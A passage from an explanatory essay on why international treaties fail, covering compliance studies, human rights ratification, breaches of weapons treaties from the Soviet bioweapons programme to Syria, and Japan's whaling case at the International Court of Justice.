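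The timing of the effects is harder to reconcile with the finding on enforcement. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification than at signature, and none once a treaty entered into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations may matter more than the law, because they bring officials, campaigners and journalists together. States may also sign when they are already about to change their policy. A sanctions clause has no legal force until the treaty does, so if sanctions caused most of the effect, we should expect it to grow once the treaty is in force. But governments may adjust early because they expect sanctions later.

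There does not seem to be a published rebuttal of the study, but later research gives its advice mixed support. *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements* (Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) examined clauses on labour standards, civil rights and the environment in more than 120 countries. It distinguished enforceable clauses from non-binding ones within the same kind of treaty, which avoids comparing treaties on subjects as different as ozone and torture. It found no evidence that the labour or civil rights clauses improved conditions, and mixed evidence on the environment. Development aid was significantly higher alongside non-binding clauses on the environment and civil rights, so rich partners may sometimes pay for improvements instead of threatening penalties.

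In *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, Foster and Voigt (2024) think a treaty's own non-compliance procedures are arguably better than litigation at changing conduct. Hoffman's results don't refute this, because Hoffman's team coded oversight and complaints but not the technical help that usually comes with non-compliance procedures.

Hoffman urged governments to include enforcement provisions in two treaties then under negotiation, on pandemics and plastic pollution. States adopted the pandemic agreement in 2025, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a commentary from that year, notes that most tools for monitoring pandemic preparedness have been voluntary or have relied on governments reporting on themselves. The plastics talks collapsed in August 2025. According to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, countries could not agree even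 on the basics, so advice on sanctions was of little use.

### What an average effect leaves out

Suppose a study finds that a treaty against acid rain made no difference. The treaty may limit sulphur from power stations when most of it comes from ships, members may ignore well-chosen limits, or the limits may be so high that every member already met them. The estimated effect is zero in each case, and averaging over dozens of treaties mixes these three kinds of failure.

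Compliance rates can overstate or understate a treaty's effect. Suppose three states, Arlen, Brask and Corro, each agree to emit no more than 70,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The figures below are in thousands of tonnes.

| State | Emissions without the treaty | Actual emissions | Obeyed the limit? | Cut due to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlen | 120 | 80 | No | 40 |
| Brask | 60 | 60 | Yes | 0 |
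| Corro | 75 | 70 | Yes | 5 |
| Total | 255 | 210 | 2 of 3 | 45 |

Arlen is the only state that violated the treaty, but it made 40 of the 45 cuts and changed the most because of the treaty. Brask complied fully because its steel industry closed for unrelated reasons, so the treaty did not change its behaviour at all. A state's compliance record therefore does not show how much the treaty affected it.

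An impact study would do better, because it would estimate the 45, but it still would not show why the lakes are dying. Suppose the lakes can absorb only 150. If all three states had obeyed the treaty, they would have emitted 200, which is 50 too many. They actually emitted 210, so 50 of the excess is due to limits that were too high and 10 to Arlen's disobedience. The treaty has worked, one party has broken it, and most of the remaining harm is due to legal failure. That diagnosis requires knowing the emissions expected without the treaty, the actual emissions, the emissions under full compliance and the level the lakes can bear. Hoffman's meta-analysis draws on studies that compare the first two.

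In real treaties, too, compliance can diverge from the treaty's effect on behavior. Meyer describes how the United States argued for a standard of "best available technology" in the European and North American negotiations on acid rain. It had already installed much of that technology, so it would have complied from the start while changing little. Conversely, a reforming government may join a human rights treaty to restrain its successors, even if it expects them to break some of the rules.

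*The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* comes closer to separating the possible causes. Its model of environmental agreements distinguishes what an institution could achieve if its members fully implemented and obeyed it from what it does achieve. The gap would measure disobedience, as in the full-compliance check. The model estimates the potential from a treaty's features, including a secretariat, a scientific body, information sharing, enforcement and the members' share of the world economy. The Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, scores 0.714 out of 1 for membership because the United States has not joined. The model assumes that such features help, but Hoffman and colleagues detected no benefit from transparency or oversight. A treaty could therefore have a high estimated potential and still require very little.

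### Ratification and human rights

The results are most discouraging for human rights, but the cause of failure is easier to identify there. The Convention against Torture forbids all torture by officials, so when a party's officials torture someone, the problem is disobedience rather than a lax limit. Missing enforcement powers are probably also to blame, since Hoffman's team found no enforcement mechanism in any human rights treaty.

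*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) is the best-known study of how much human rights treaties achieve without enforcement powers. It uses data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. In a simple comparison, countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not, though breaches were common.

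The results changed once Hathaway controlled for other influences, such as economic development, war and democracy. Ratifying countries then often had worse ratings than expected, and no treaty was reliably linked to better practice overall. Ratification was associated with better practice only in fully democratic countries.

Hathaway argues that ratifying a treaty both creates a legal duty and announces a government's position to the world. When other states reward the announcement and hardly anyone checks the conduct, a repressive government can ratify with little consequence and escape some of the pressure to reform. On this account, a treaty without enforcement can be worse than no treaty. Poirier and Hoffman give a similar explanation for the later finding on the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

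Hathaway did not claim to have proved that treaties make governments more repressive. Countries with worse practices may be more eager to ratify, and observers may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. States choose which treaties to join, and Simmons warns that the methods for correcting for this are "highly imperfect". Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's effect, because countries that never ratify may still adopt its norms.

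The ratings may also have changed meaning. PoliSciData's *Treaty Ratification Boosts Human Rights* describes work by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who found a positive relationship between ratification and compliance after allowing for changing standards of accountability. If monitors look harder for abuse and count more things as abuse, a country that treats prisoners the same way will get a worse score each decade. Ratifications accumulate over the same decades, so the treaties seem to make things worse. This also matters for Hoffman's meta-analysis, because several of the negative results on human rights come from ratings of this kind, and combining studies reduces random error but can't remove a bias they share.

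In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons used statistics and case studies to reach the more hopeful conclusion that ratification leads on average to better practice on civil and political rights, women's rights and torture. Simmons attributes this mainly to people inside the country who have a stake in the rights, and little of it to the United Nations or other states. These people can use the treaty in lawsuits, elections and protests, which gives it something like enforcement even if its text provides for none.

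Citizens can enforce a treaty only where courts and organisations are able to act. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2007) reports growing evidence that human rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong, and may fail with the worst abusers. Hathaway's result for full democracies is consistent with this. An average over all countries therefore combines places where citizens can enforce a treaty with places where nobody can, so a treaty with a small average effect could still have a large effect in the first group.

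*Twilight or dark glasses?*, an OpenGlobalRights reply to the American law professor Eric Posner, accepts his point that international organisations are badly equipped to enforce human rights and that states have little interest in doing so. It denies that this makes the law useless.

### Is compliance too narrow a measure?

Howse and Teitel, in *Beyond Compliance*, object to the whole approach of compliance studies. They argue that these studies treat a rule as having a fixed meaning and then check whether states obey it, when much of a rule's effect depends on how people interpret it. On their view, looking for obedience, or even for outcomes moving in the intended direction, misses much of what international law does.

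Some of international law's effects come through bargaining. In a long dispute over softwood lumber, the United States restricted imports from Canada. Canada had legal claims under trade law but could not be sure that the United States would comply with further rulings, and it eventually settled. Howse and Teitel think this settlement, which was neither compliance nor a simple breach, would be equally hard to explain if no rules had restrained the United States or if Canada had expected it to comply fully.

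States can also do more than a rule requires, which Howse and Teitel call "ultracompliance". The WTO's agreement on intellectual property allows governments, in some circumstances, to license a patented medicine to other manufacturers without the owner's consent. The United States and the pharmaceutical industry persuaded many governments that this exception was largely unusable, until WTO members negotiated a text to clarify it. If patients went without affordable medicine in the meantime, the cause was governments' failure to use a freedom they already had, not a strict rule or a breach. Asking the six questions would not reveal this.

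Howse and Teitel's most striking example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted basic human rights norms but hardly complied with them. Dissidents could now hold their governments to these promises, which Howse and Teitel think arguably hastened the end of communism. But the accords were a political declaration, not a binding treaty, so the example may be better evidence for the power of public promises than for the power of law.

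Howse and Teitel also give a reason to doubt results like Hathaway's. They cite research suggesting that human rights treaties can help make a transition to democracy harder to reverse. If so, a study that compares only countries with similar levels of democracy misses part of the treaties' effect. But a study that doesn't control for democracy would attribute to treaties improvements that democracy produced by itself, and the available data may not be good enough to separate the two effects.

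If the broader approach can count obedience, disobedience and excessive obedience all as signs that law matters, it is difficult to say what evidence would show that it doesn't. Howse and Teitel accept that compliance is important to anyone who wants to know whether a law achieves its purpose. For a single violation, the narrow questions still seem the right ones to ask first. Howse and Teitel's objection applies more strongly to judgments about a whole treaty, where a researcher who looks only at whether members obey may overlook dissidents, negotiators and states outside the treaty.

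## What did cheating on weapons treaties reveal?

Single cases can show why a particular treaty failed, which an average over dozens of treaties cannot, and inspectors and defectors have documented a few breaches of weapons treaties in detail. Detection was decisive in most of these cases. As Dai (2002) points out in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, states have to detect a violation before they can enforce a rule, and they can often leave that job to the victims. WTO members, for example, wait for an injured state to complain, and exporters soon notice an illegal tariff. A secret weapons programme has no victims until somebody uses the weapons, so a treaty against it needs inspectors, or its members will depend on spies and defectors.

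### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile them. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony for the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the research ban and the on-site verification arrangements from the British draft. A member that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

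The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. By Leitenberg's account, the programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested thirteen agents and the means to deliver them. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the research.

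The managerial school usually attributes violations to ambiguity or incapacity, but neither fits the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, so the officials in charge evidently understood the rule.

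Their reasons for breaking it are less certain. The documents remain secret, so Zilinskas relies largely on interviews with former Biopreparat employees and on studies of how the Soviet military made decisions. In this account, leading biologists wanted support for genetic engineering, in which the Soviet Union lagged, and told the generals that the technology could produce better weapons. The general who ran the programme probably also argued that the United States had only pretended to end its own programme and had moved the work into companies and universities.

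American agencies had encouraged that suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send Moscow false messages that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, suggests that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. But after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded in his testimony that the deception had no effect on the decision to violate the convention.

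The first public sign of the programme was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, after spores escaped from a military plant. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), the British weapons inspector David Kelly writes that Western governments grew suspicious but organised no concerted response. Senior politicians, he writes, took the matter up only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989.

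Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and denied it. He let a joint American and British team visit four institutes in January 1991, but long negotiations over the terms gave the staff time to clean up. Kelly reports that officials at one institute kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by falsely claiming a quarantine. At another, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

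In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. In 1993 and 1994 the visitors found hardened production buildings and space for weapons-filling lines at civilian sites. Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Western funding achieved more than inspections. Leitenberg credits American and European conversion programmes with opening the Biopreparat and agricultural institutes to outsiders, who could then see that the work there had become legitimate. The three main military laboratories were still closed in 2014.

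The convention bound the Soviet Union and forbade what it did, so the answers to the first two of the six questions are yes. The answer to the third is no, because nobody had the right to inspect. The fourth is doubtful, since any complaint would have gone to a council where the Soviet Union could veto the response. The diagnosis is a lack of enforcement powers, as on the Tarrow. Full compliance would have removed the stockpiles and factories, but some of the laboratory work might have survived, because the negotiators had cut the ban on research.

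### What counts as a peaceful purpose?

The convention's wording made the Soviet programme easier to deny. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the ban applies only to germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore keep some anthrax to make vaccine, for example.

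The Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs by purpose, so it can cover inventions its drafters never imagined, whereas a list of banned germs would have gone out of date. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, argues that the convention already obliges states to prevent the misuse of pathogens built from synthetic DNA. Berman still finds its terms outdated and wants members to confirm this reading at a review conference.

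A forbidden laboratory can look much like a permitted one, and equipment poses the same difficulty. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the convention covered, and the United States objected that no state should decide this alone. The United States interprets the ban as covering items whose design shows that they could have no other use, but the ICRC says few items would meet that standard.

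Governments on both sides have benefited from the vagueness. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have described the Soviet programme as purely defensive and therefore lawful. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites a September 2001 New York Times report that American germ research was pushing the treaty's limits. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to the other members.

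The treaty's wording is a problem for a small defensive laboratory, where two honest lawyers might disagree about what is allowed. It does not excuse the Soviet Union, which had no peaceful use for bomblets full of plague, and a tighter definition would not have exposed the Soviet factories. But the definition does affect what inspectors would need. Finding anthrax proves little, so they would have to examine a site's records and talk to its staff to judge how much anthrax it could justify.

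### Why the convention still has no inspectors

The discovery of Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1991 led members of the Biological Weapons Convention to reconsider verification. A group of experts examined 21 possible measures. According to a United Nations record, its task was to find ways to determine whether a state held agents in types and quantities it could not justify. Delegates then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to negotiate a binding protocol. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament institute, describes how the negotiations failed. Delegates put square brackets around the words they disputed, and the last full draft still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets.

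The chair proposed a compromise text in 2001, and the United States rejected it that summer, saying it would be ineffective. Revill and colleagues add that the US government wanted to protect its biodefence secrets and that American drug companies feared the theft of commercial information. That fear came partly from the visits under the agreement with Russia. When Russian inspectors asked to see two Pfizer sites in 1994, the company resisted until Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

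When a review conference opened in November 2001, the United States accused several countries of cheating. On 7 December, less than two hours before the conference was due to close, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The chair suspended the conference for almost a year. The American proposals covered investigations of suspicious outbreaks but not of suspect facilities, and Rissanen argues that the accusations inadvertently strengthened the case for the inspections the United States had rejected.

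The visits to Russia are probably the best evidence on whether the protocol would have caught a programme like the Soviet one, and that evidence is mixed. The teams saw incriminating equipment even under restrictive rules, but they went to those sites because a defector had told them where to look. Revill and colleagues also warn that good technology is of little use without an accepted procedure for invoking it, and they recommend working out exactly how a member should refer a suspected breach to the Security Council. Russia made the only formal complaint so far, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted against an investigation.

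The members returned to the subject that same year by creating a working group. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections at recent sessions. At the August 2026 session, the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

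By the end of that session, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, but much of its text on verification lists topics for later discussion, so an inspection system is further off than the percentage might suggest. The agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless delegates accept the whole report. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

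CBW Events does not regard the convention as a failure. Biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared, and Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit. The Soviet case shows only that the convention could not stop or expose a government determined to break it.

### Iraq and the material nobody declared

Unlike the biological convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 provided for verification. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency cannot punish anyone. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violator to the Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

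Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They confirmed that the uranium Iraq had declared was still there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich other uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to open everything to inspection. A defector told the Americans about a secret enrichment method, and in June inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away the equipment while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. In July the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement.

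The rule bound Iraq and forbade the conduct, so the diagnosis again depends on detection, but it is less clear than in the Soviet case. The standard safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and allowed "special inspections" beyond the routine ones. The agency had never used them to look for a hidden site, and its inspectors normally went to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency's powers were therefore too narrow, but it had also left some of them unused, partly because it had little information on which to base a request.

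Governments fixed both faults. In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places and use intelligence from member states. New legal authority took until 1997, when the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state can add to its existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, enrichment research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice and sometimes with two hours', and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. They can also visit other places under certain conditions.

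About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Argentina and Brazil, which have large civilian programmes, had not joined a quarter of a century after its adoption. The protocol changes the answer to the third of the six questions to "yes" only for states that accept it.

In the next case, Wasil and colleagues recount, an exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency confirmed a breach, its board referred Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions led to a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, as the inspectors verified, and then gradually stopped. Detection and punishment had worked well enough to produce a settlement,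 but it broke down because one of the enforcing states left.

### North Korea and the withdrawal clause

North Korea was the first country where the inspectors used their new methods. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, and only about 90 grams. The agency analyzed samples and found that North Korea had done so several times. It asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected the waste from the separation was kept, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

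Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice and explain the events, but nobody else has to agree. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

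Until 2003, the failure over North Korea was one of enforcement. The NPT applied, inspectors had detected the breach and the Security Council had the authority to act. But in 1993 the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the treaty, and when the IAEA board referred the matter again in 2003, the Council took no action, with China opposed to pressure. Sanctions might not have worked, however, because North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

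After January 2003 the answer to the first question is uncertain. Some governments consider North Korea's withdrawal invalid, and the treaty's members have never formally settled the matter. If it was valid, building the bomb after that date did not breach the NPT. The enforcement failure would then have become a legal one, much as it would on the Velm if the downstream state suspended its treaty, except that here the violator would have ended the obligation.

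The Security Council closed that gap after the test by ordering North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, and it also imposed sanctions. The order binds North Korea whether or not it belongs to the NPT. North Korea has since carried out five more tests, the last in 2017, so the failure is again one of enforcement. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

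States have not amended Article X, the NPT's withdrawal clause. Some governments have proposed that a state leaving the treaty should have to return nuclear equipment it obtained as a member, and the Security Council affirmed in 2009 that withdrawal does not excuse earlier violations. Neither measure would stop a state from leaving. A stricter clause might also have kept some states from joining, because many governments accept demanding treaties only if they can leave them.

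### Syria's chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest verification system of the treaties discussed here. Its members must give up chemical weapons and destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects members, and Wasil and colleagues note that it can also investigate alleged violations in any member state.

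Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The convention therefore did not forbid its stockpile. But using the weapons was already illegal, since customary law prohibits it and Syria belonged to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical weapons in war. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped remove and destroy. The Security Council warned that it would impose sanctions or other coercive measures if Syria broke its promises.

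The attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine for industrial use because the Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by their purpose, but dropping barrels of it on people was plainly forbidden. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, which meant Syria had either hidden part of its stock or made more.

A joint team from the UN and the OPCW attributed several chlorine attacks and the attack on Khan Shaykhun to the Syrian government, and mustard gas attacks to the Islamic State group. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the team's earlier findings, and that autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

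Here the answer to each of the first four questions is "yes", at least for attacks after Syria joined the treaty. The clearest enforcement failure in this section comes at the fifth question, because one permanent member protected an ally by blocking first the penalty and then the investigation.

The other governments got around the veto in two ways. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018, without the Council's authority and, on most readings, in breach of the UN Charter. Members of the OPCW acted through the organisation itself, where no state has a veto. In 2018 they voted to let it name the users of chemical weapons, and in 2020 its investigators held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The suspension was outcasting in Hathaway and Shapiro's sense,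 but it took away little that Syria valued. The OPCW gained real access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities agreed to cooperate.

### Three inspections or seven

In the remaining case, fear of cheating determined what the law prohibited. Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on verifying limits on AI, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

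The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Tests above ground were much easier to detect from abroad because their fallout drifted across borders. An inspection could establish whether a tremor was a test, but it also gave the visitors a chance to spy, so each government had to weigh the risk of missing a test against the risk of admitting inspectors. Scientists could not calculate the right number of inspections, and Daley treats both governments' figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

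Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians used technical doubts. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, but how easily it could cheat this way depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Supporters stressed how difficult the work would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

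The two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections, the procedures for them and the treaty's wording. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris across borders. Over the following decades the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand tests underground. The answer to the second question, whether the rule forbade the conduct, is no for nearly all of them, so this is a legal failure if the aim was to stop the development of new weapons. If the aim was to reduce fallout, the treaty did much better. France and China, which had not joined, carried out the main atmospheric tests after 1963.

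Negotiators could not agree on inspectors for either the 1963 partial test ban or the 1972 biological weapons treaty. In 1963 they limited the ban to tests that each side could detect from outside, and in 1972 they kept a broad ban without a way to detect violations. The test ban had few violations, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a shallow agreement. The biological treaty created a norm that nearly every government accepts, but there was also a large secret violation. It is hard to say which bargain was better. The test ban removed the harm that most worried the public, but a biological treaty limited to what satellites could see in 1972 would have prohibited almost nothing.

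Better detection eventually made a wider test ban possible. Daley describes how an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring system later adopted in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The system's stations have recorded every North Korean test. But the treaty has not entered into force, because all 44 states it names must ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. On-site inspections cannot begin until they do.

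### What states repaired

The table counts a new right to inspect or investigate as a repair to a treaty's powers, not to its text.

| Case | First "no" | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Question 3: nobody could inspect | Missing enforcement powers | None in the treaty; talks continue |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Question 3: inspectors checked declared sites | Powers too narrow, some unused | Powers, for states that accept the Additional Protocol |
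| North Korea before 2003 | Question 5: weak response to a known breach | Enforcement failure | Sanctions from 2006, later weakened |
| North Korea after 2003 | Question 1, if its withdrawal was valid | Legal failure under the NPT | A new binding order, which it disobeys |
| Syria after 2013 | Question 5: vetoes | Enforcement failure | Power to name the attacker; the veto remains |
| Underground tests after 1963 | Question 2: the treaty permitted them | Legal failure, due partly to doubts about detection | Text agreed in 1996 but not in force |

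Repairs to the treaties seem to have depended as much on who had cheated as on what was wrong. Iraq had just lost a war and had no protector on the Security Council, so governments could use its case to tighten the rules for everyone. The Soviet Union was a permanent member, and the two countries that pressed hardest for the truth were also worried about undermining Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

Fixing one weakness can also expose another. Iraq deceived inspectors who looked only at what it had declared. When the same agency caught North Korea a year later, the breach was no longer secret, but the Security Council still did little about it. The investigators in Syria went further and named the air force that dropped the weapons. Better detection will deter a government that fears how others would respond, but Syria's government could see from the Security Council vetoes that it had little to fear.

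## What did breaches of environmental treaties reveal?

Governments that cheated on weapons treaties hid what they were doing, but Japan published its plans for killing whales, and lawyers argued for decades about whether the hunt broke the rules. The law was clearer for the gas CFC-11. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, all agreed that producing it for foams and refrigerators was illegal, but the official figures recorded no production.

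### Whaling for science

The 1946 whaling convention sets its catch limits in an annex called the Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend. An amendment binds every member that does not object to it. In 1982 the commission set the limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began killing minke whales in the Antarctic under Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" in whatever numbers it thinks fit. The convention's other rules do not apply to whaling under such a permit, and the whalers may sell the meat.

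This programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced it with JARPA II, which had annual targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The commission's Scientific Committee could comment on the permits but could not refuse them. The whales were therefore much like the 100 tonnes of cod caught for research in the invented fishery. An exemption is a legal failure when it permits the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. Article VIII was especially prone to this because the government seeking the exemption also decided whether its whaling qualified.

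Australia was able to sue Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010 because both countries had already accepted the court's jurisdiction. The judgment, summarised in the court's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), held that whether a state's hunt is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges would ask whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

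This test let the judges avoid deciding what good science is. They rejected Australia's four-part definition of research and did not judge the merit of Japan's objectives. They also did not look for a hidden commercial motive, since officials may have several motives. Selling the meat was not enough to disqualify the programme, but a state could not fund its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

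JARPA II failed the test mainly because of its scale. Its minke target was about double that of the earlier programme, although the two had much the same objectives. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Catches also fell far below the targets. In seven seasons the whalers took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and their minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13. Japan said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catches, yet it never lowered the targets. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could cite two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives.

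The court found by twelve votes to four that Japan had breached three obligations. Japan had set catch limits above zero in every year since 2005, used a factory ship to take fin whales when the Schedule allowed factory ships only for minke whales, and hunted fin whales in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. The sanctuary rule did not protect minke whales from Japanese ships because Japan had objected to it for that species. But the court found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review.

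### From breach to exit

The court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permit that was not for scientific research, but the judges thought this unnecessary because the convention already prohibited such permits. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, pointed out that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific, or Norway and Iceland, which had objected to the moratorium and were not bound by it.

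Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the season after the ruling. In late 2015 it began a new research programme there, NEWREP-A, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year, although a review panel had said that Japan had not shown it needed to kill whales for this research. The quota was well under half the old target, but the whalers filled it, killing more than three times as many whales as in 2012–13, when the unlawful programme had its smallest catch.

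No court decided whether NEWREP-A was lawful. In October 2015 Japan had excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. In September 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. That December Japan announced that it was leaving the convention, which allows any member to withdraw at the end of June if it gives notice by 1 January. On 1 July 2019 its whalers began hunting commercially in Japanese waters.

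| Period | Legal position | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2005, JARPA | No court examined the permits | Apparent legal failure: conduct exempted |
| 2005–2014, JARPA II | Breach of three obligations | Disobedience, which the commission could not stop and the court did |
| 2015–2019, NEWREP-A | Never decided | Missing enforcement powers, if it was a breach |
| Since July 2019 | The moratorium does not bind Japan | Legal failure: actor not bound |

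The answers to the six questions differ at each stage, although Japan wanted to continue whaling throughout. Japan attends the commission as an observer and is still a party to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to work through appropriate international organisations to conserve whales. However, that duty does not include a catch limit.

Leaving Article VIII out of the convention would have closed the loophole, but Japan might then have kept its objection to the moratorium or withdrawn decades earlier. A narrower exemption would not have settled the deeper disagreement to which Judge Owada traced the case in his dissent. Australia and New Zealand thought the convention had evolved with attitudes to whales, while Japan thought it was still an agreement for managing a fishery, as in 1946.

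Japan's withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission had mixed results for conservation. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left, as Australia had wanted. But no treaty body now sets limits for the hunt in Japanese waters, and Japan added fin whales to that hunt in 2024.

### A gas that nobody reported making

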